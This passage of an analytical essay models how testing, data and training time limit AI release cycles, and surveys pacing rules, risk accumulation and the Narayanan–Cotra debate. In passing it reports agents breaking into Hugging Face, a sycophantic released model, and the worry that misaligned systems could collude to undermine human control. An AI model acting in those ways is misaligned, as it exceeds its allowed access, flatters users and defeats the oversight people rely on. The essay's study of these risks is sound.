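The share of candidates rejected depends on how reliable they are. A candidate that fails once in ten million requests passes the original test 74% of the time, so a team that rejects one in four probably has candidates about ten times as reliable as the target. If candidates are only twice as reliable as the target, 22% pass and the average cycle is about 400 days. A longer test would save time in that case. With 17 million tests and up to ten failures allowed, each attempt takes 230 days, but 77% of candidates pass, so the average cycle falls to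 about 300 days.

### Where testing takes longest

The table keeps 30 days each for data and training and a rejection rate of one in four. It changes only what the team has to test, and every test has to finish without a failure.

| What the team tests | Testing capacity | Testing time | Release cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million chatbot answers, scored automatically | 1,000 copies, ten seconds per answer | 8 hours | 80 days |
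| 3 million agent tasks, scored automatically | 1,000 copies, one hour per task | 125 days | 247 days |
| 3 million answers that need expert judgement | 100 experts, 50 answers a day each | 600 days | 880 days |
| 275 million miles without a death | 2,000 cars, day and night at 25 miles an hour | 229 days | 386 days |
| A harm that takes six months to appear | Any number of users | 180 days | 320 days |

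For chatbot answers, data and training take almost all the time. In the other cases, testing takes most of the time, and the developer can't always speed it up. Ten times as many processors would cut the testing of agents from 125 days to less than two weeks. Ten times as many cars or qualified experts would have a similar effect, but they are much harder to obtain. More users can reveal rarer harms, but they don't shorten the wait for a harm that takes six months to appear.

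Collecting data can become the slowest stage when a system isn't yet good enough for a stricter target. In the peg-insertion experiments with a robot arm and a 10 mm clearance, cutting failures tenfold took about 25 times as many demonstrations. If the team collects them at a constant speed, 30 days of data collection becomes 750. With 300 days of testing, the release cycle is 1,440 days, or about four years. In all the peg-insertion experiments, the data needed for a lower failure rate grew faster than the number of tests needed to confirm it.

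### What the formula leaves out

Teams start work on the next version before the current one passes. If separate groups gather data, train and test at the same time, the slowest stage determines the interval between accepted versions. In the first example that interval is 30/0.75, or 40 days, although each attempt still takes 90 days from start to finish. With the stricter target the interval falls only from 480 to 400 days, because all the versions share the same testing capacity.

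Developers also save time by combining changes. Suppose each change has a 5% chance of introducing a critical fault. If the team builds and tests every change separately, each accepted change takes 95 days. If it puts five into each version, 23% of versions fail, but each accepted change takes only 23 days. Combining about 20 gives the shortest time, about 13 days per accepted change, even though the team would reject almost two-thirds of its versions. In practice, it would also have to find which change caused each failure.

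The formula also treats all failures alike. A developer might accept one badly formatted answer in 1,000 but want fewer than one wrongful deletion in a million tasks. The developer would then need separate targets, and the strictest would usually determine how long testing takes.

### How risk accumulates

A version can pass its tests and still be dangerous. If each release has a 1% chance of causing a critical failure, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one critical failure in m releases is 1 − 0.99^m. Over a year, that is about 11% with monthly releases and 41% with weekly ones. A developer releasing monthly would have to reduce the risk per release to about 1 in 1,200 to keep the yearly risk at 1%.

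The amount of extra testing needed to catch bad versions depends on why they pass. Suppose 1 candidate in 20 is critically broken, roughly the rate at which OpenAI has withdrawn or shelved versions, and the tests miss 20% of these. About 1% of released versions are then broken. If the tests miss them only by chance, because the fault seldom appears, running twice as many tests cuts the missed share to 4%. The chance of at least one broken version in 12 releases then falls to about 2.5%. Running more tests doesn't help if they don't measure that kind of fault at all, as happened with sycophancy in GPT-4o.

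Releasing less often isn't always safer. A developer that replaces 12 small releases with four large ones reduces the total risk only if each large release is less than three times as risky as a small one.

### How fast AI is improving now

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, this length roughly doubles during a 120-day release cycle and grows about 21-fold during a 480-day cycle.

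The earlier trend was slower, with a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). METR notes that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. As of January 2026, it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

Progress on work that is hard to score is less certain. In METR's latest tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends exaggerate progress in real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal use, where the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

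If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold each year. When every step carries the same small risk of failure, an agent must then cut that risk to a tenth each year just to keep its failure rate per task constant. Tests also take longer. If running time grows in proportion to task length, and testing capacity grows fivefold a year, as the computation used to train leading models has, developers can run only half as many of the longest tests each year as the year before.

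New versions already come out more often than once every 120 days. OpenAI's 25 most recent text models came out on 16 days, about 23 days apart on average. It released major models in July, September and November 2026, about two months apart. At 100,000 tests a day, 60 days are enough for 6 million tests. If none fails, they can show that fewer than 1 answer in 2 million is a failure. But if an agent needs 27 hours for each of its longest tasks, 1,000 copies can finish only about 53,000 of them in 60 days. If none of those fails, they can show only that fewer than 1 task in 18,000 is a failure.

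Companies also develop new models quickly internally. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of its models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Rodriguez points out that faster development leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next one.

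Few published figures show how long developers test each version. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI planned to use automated tests and occasional deeper reviews to keep up with frequent updates.

In 2026 OpenAI began requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. If that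 made both training and testing take 20% longer, the 120-day release cycle would become 136 days.

### Rules that tie testing to progress

A developer can schedule its tests by how much computing power it has put into a model. Early versions of Anthropic's scaling policy called for a new evaluation after a set rise in computing power or after a set time. If the set rise is fourfold and training computation grows fivefold a year, new tests are due about every ten months. If better algorithms also make each unit of computation ten times as effective each year, as Ho estimates, tests are due about every four months. A time limit ensures that tests also cover improvements that take little training, such as better tools and instructions.

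Neither trigger measures what a model can do, so newer rules depend more on its abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the release of a model with a High capability, meaning a capability that could make existing ways of causing severe harm more dangerous. It also requires safeguards during development if the capability is Critical, meaning that it could create new ways of causing severe harm.

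Such thresholds are useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed them. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the point at which AI lets the company make two years' worth of progress in one. By then, it plans to be monitoring all its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached that point. METR's estimate for October is a twofold speed-up, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. The AI commentator Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, now at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

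OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for another approach, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. When OpenAI paused training in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

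OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on a limit based on how well models predict text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) explains that developers wouldn't go beyond the limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. On held-out text from OpenAI's code, the loss, which is lower when a model predicts better, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

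This would limit the size of an improvement directly, but developers use different data, so their figures aren't comparable. Reasoning at length before answering also makes a model more capable without lowering its loss, so a model could gain dangerous abilities while staying within the limit.

The simplest rule is a waiting period. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed starting its next model's initial training by at least six weeks.

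A waiting period limits how often AI can improve itself, even if research and training take almost no time. If each generation needs the previous one's help, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. Longer waits also allow more testing. At 100,000 tests a day, testers who see no failures can rule out failure rates above 1 in 470,000 after 14 days and above 1 in 3 million after 90 days.

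Developers have a strong incentive to avoid these delays. In the formula, a company that does no testing and rejects nothing can release a version every 60 days, or eight versions in the 480 days a careful rival spends on one accepted version. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause was a real competitive disadvantage. It calls for shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk doesn't rise.

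Political leaders and executives disagree about whether such limits are justified. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants the industry to slow down and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea. Opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump, argue that the dangers are exaggerated. Some also fear that restrictions would let China overtake the United States.

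Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks that worry is manageable, and objects that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes developers can build advanced AI safely.

### Does the outside world limit the speed of AI?

Narayanan's view that the outside world slows AI fits well where testing depends on experts, driving on real roads, or waiting for harm to appear. In his conversation with Cotra, he says the consequences of errors also matter, not just the difficulty of getting data. He argues that a tool that writes research reports is already more useful than an agent that shops online, because the shopping agent's mistakes can be costly.

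Cotra asked whether he would change his mind if a small team built an agent that shopped reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell. He said that would be very convincing, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen no evidence that more computation alone would make agents reliable.

Much of the disagreement between Narayanan and Cotra is about which users matter. Narayanan expects AI to change the economy gradually over decades. Cotra agrees that the most cautious employers will take a long time to adopt it, but she worries about where the first dangerous effects will appear. By the formula, a hospital that waits for experts to judge 3 million answers might accept a new version every 880 days. An AI company that uses a new model for its own research as soon as training ends doesn't have to wait for tests.

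Cotra suggested testing her view by looking inside AI companies to see whether they were quickly handing broad decisions to AI. Narayanan said such evidence would substantially change his mind. METR's investigation provides part of that evidence, since it found that AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. However, human researchers still control the work and mostly use AI as an assistant, so Anthropic hasn't yet made the wide transfer of authority that Cotra described.

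### Could automated research outrun these limits?

If AI takes over AI research, each new system could help build the next one faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this could speed up progress even without more or better hardware. It finds that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it has to grow. The two main obstacles it considers are the computation that experiments need and the months it takes to train a new system, both of which better algorithms could reduce.

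If automation cut the time for data and training to zero, the release cycle would fall from 120 days to 40 with the first target and from 480 to 400 with the stricter one. The remaining time is for testing, which faster research alone can't eliminate. This limits only developers that wait for the tests to finish. If a developer doesn't wait, automated research could raise capabilities much faster than evidence of their safety accumulates.

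AI can also speed up some of the testing. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of running AI models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the same hardware could run four times as many tests after a year, cutting 300 days of testing to 75. This helps when a computer can score the answers, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a harm that takes six months to appear. METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations suggests that people still have to decide what to test for now.

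Anthropic's experience supports predictions of fast progress, but not yet the most extreme ones. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If data collection and training became 12 times as fast but testing didn't change, the 120-day cycle would fall to 47 days, making releases about 2.6 times as frequent. The measured acceleration is smaller, a factor of 1.9. Employees may overestimate their gains, and part of the work may depend on computation that greater productivity doesn't speed up.

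### Learning by building and testing

Some people argue that delay has a hidden drawback because developers learn most about safety from real systems. For example, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after it released a sycophantic model, and redesigned its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan argues that society can build up defenses by dealing with weaker AI first. He thinks trying to prevent every dangerous situation can leave people unprepared when prevention fails.

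The same argument applies to safety rules. Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research could take decades to produce mature methods. He recommended that companies adopt rough commitments early and improve them with experience. For example, a company could promise certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability.

Learning from each release makes a large difference to accumulated risk. If the chance of a critical failure starts at 1% and falls by a tenth after each release, the total risk over 12 releases is about 7%, compared with 11% if the chance stays at 1%. The total also stays below 10% however many releases follow. If new abilities instead raise the chance by a tenth each time, the total after 12 releases is about 19%. There is no good public measurement of which is happening.

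Learning from releases doesn't necessarily justify releasing faster. In 1,440 days, a team with a 120-day cycle makes 12 releases and one with a 480-day cycle makes three. If both learn at the same rate per release, the slower team's total risk over that period is 2.7%, compared with 7% for the faster one. The slower team may also learn from its longer tests without exposing the public to each failure. The case for faster releases is stronger when important faults appear only in wide use, as long as people can notice and repair them.

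### Failures that allow no second try

A developer can't learn from a failure it can't survive or undo. Cotra believes some level of capability would be too dangerous to develop without protective measures that might take years to put in place. She argues that powerful AI systems, if misaligned, might work together to undermine human control, so people couldn't rely on some of them to restrain the others.

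Testing alone can't show that an irreversible disaster is rare enough. Suppose an AI system handles 10 million conversations a day, and the developer wants less than a 1% chance of such a disaster in a year. The chance per conversation must then be below about 1 in 365 billion. Showing this by testing would take about 1.1 trillion conversations without a disaster, or 30,000 years at 100,000 conversations a day. With a thousand times the testing capacity, it would still take 30 years.

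The tests may be dangerous. The formula includes only the time lost to a rejected candidate, but a system could do lasting damage before anyone rejects it. If each test had a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing such damage, the total risk would be 0.3% for 3 million tests and 3% for the 30 million tests needed for the stricter target. Isolation can reduce this risk. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure the models will behave as intended.

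Narayanan expects risks to grow gradually enough for people to respond, provided they measure the right things. Cotra asks what he would do if the first trial of its kind showed that AI could already guide high-school students through making smallpox. He would prefer to control the necessary materials, but could support some form of pause if the evidence were compelling and attackers couldn't use an equally capable open model instead. Cotra thinks they disagree most about how quickly such risks might emerge, and with how little warning.
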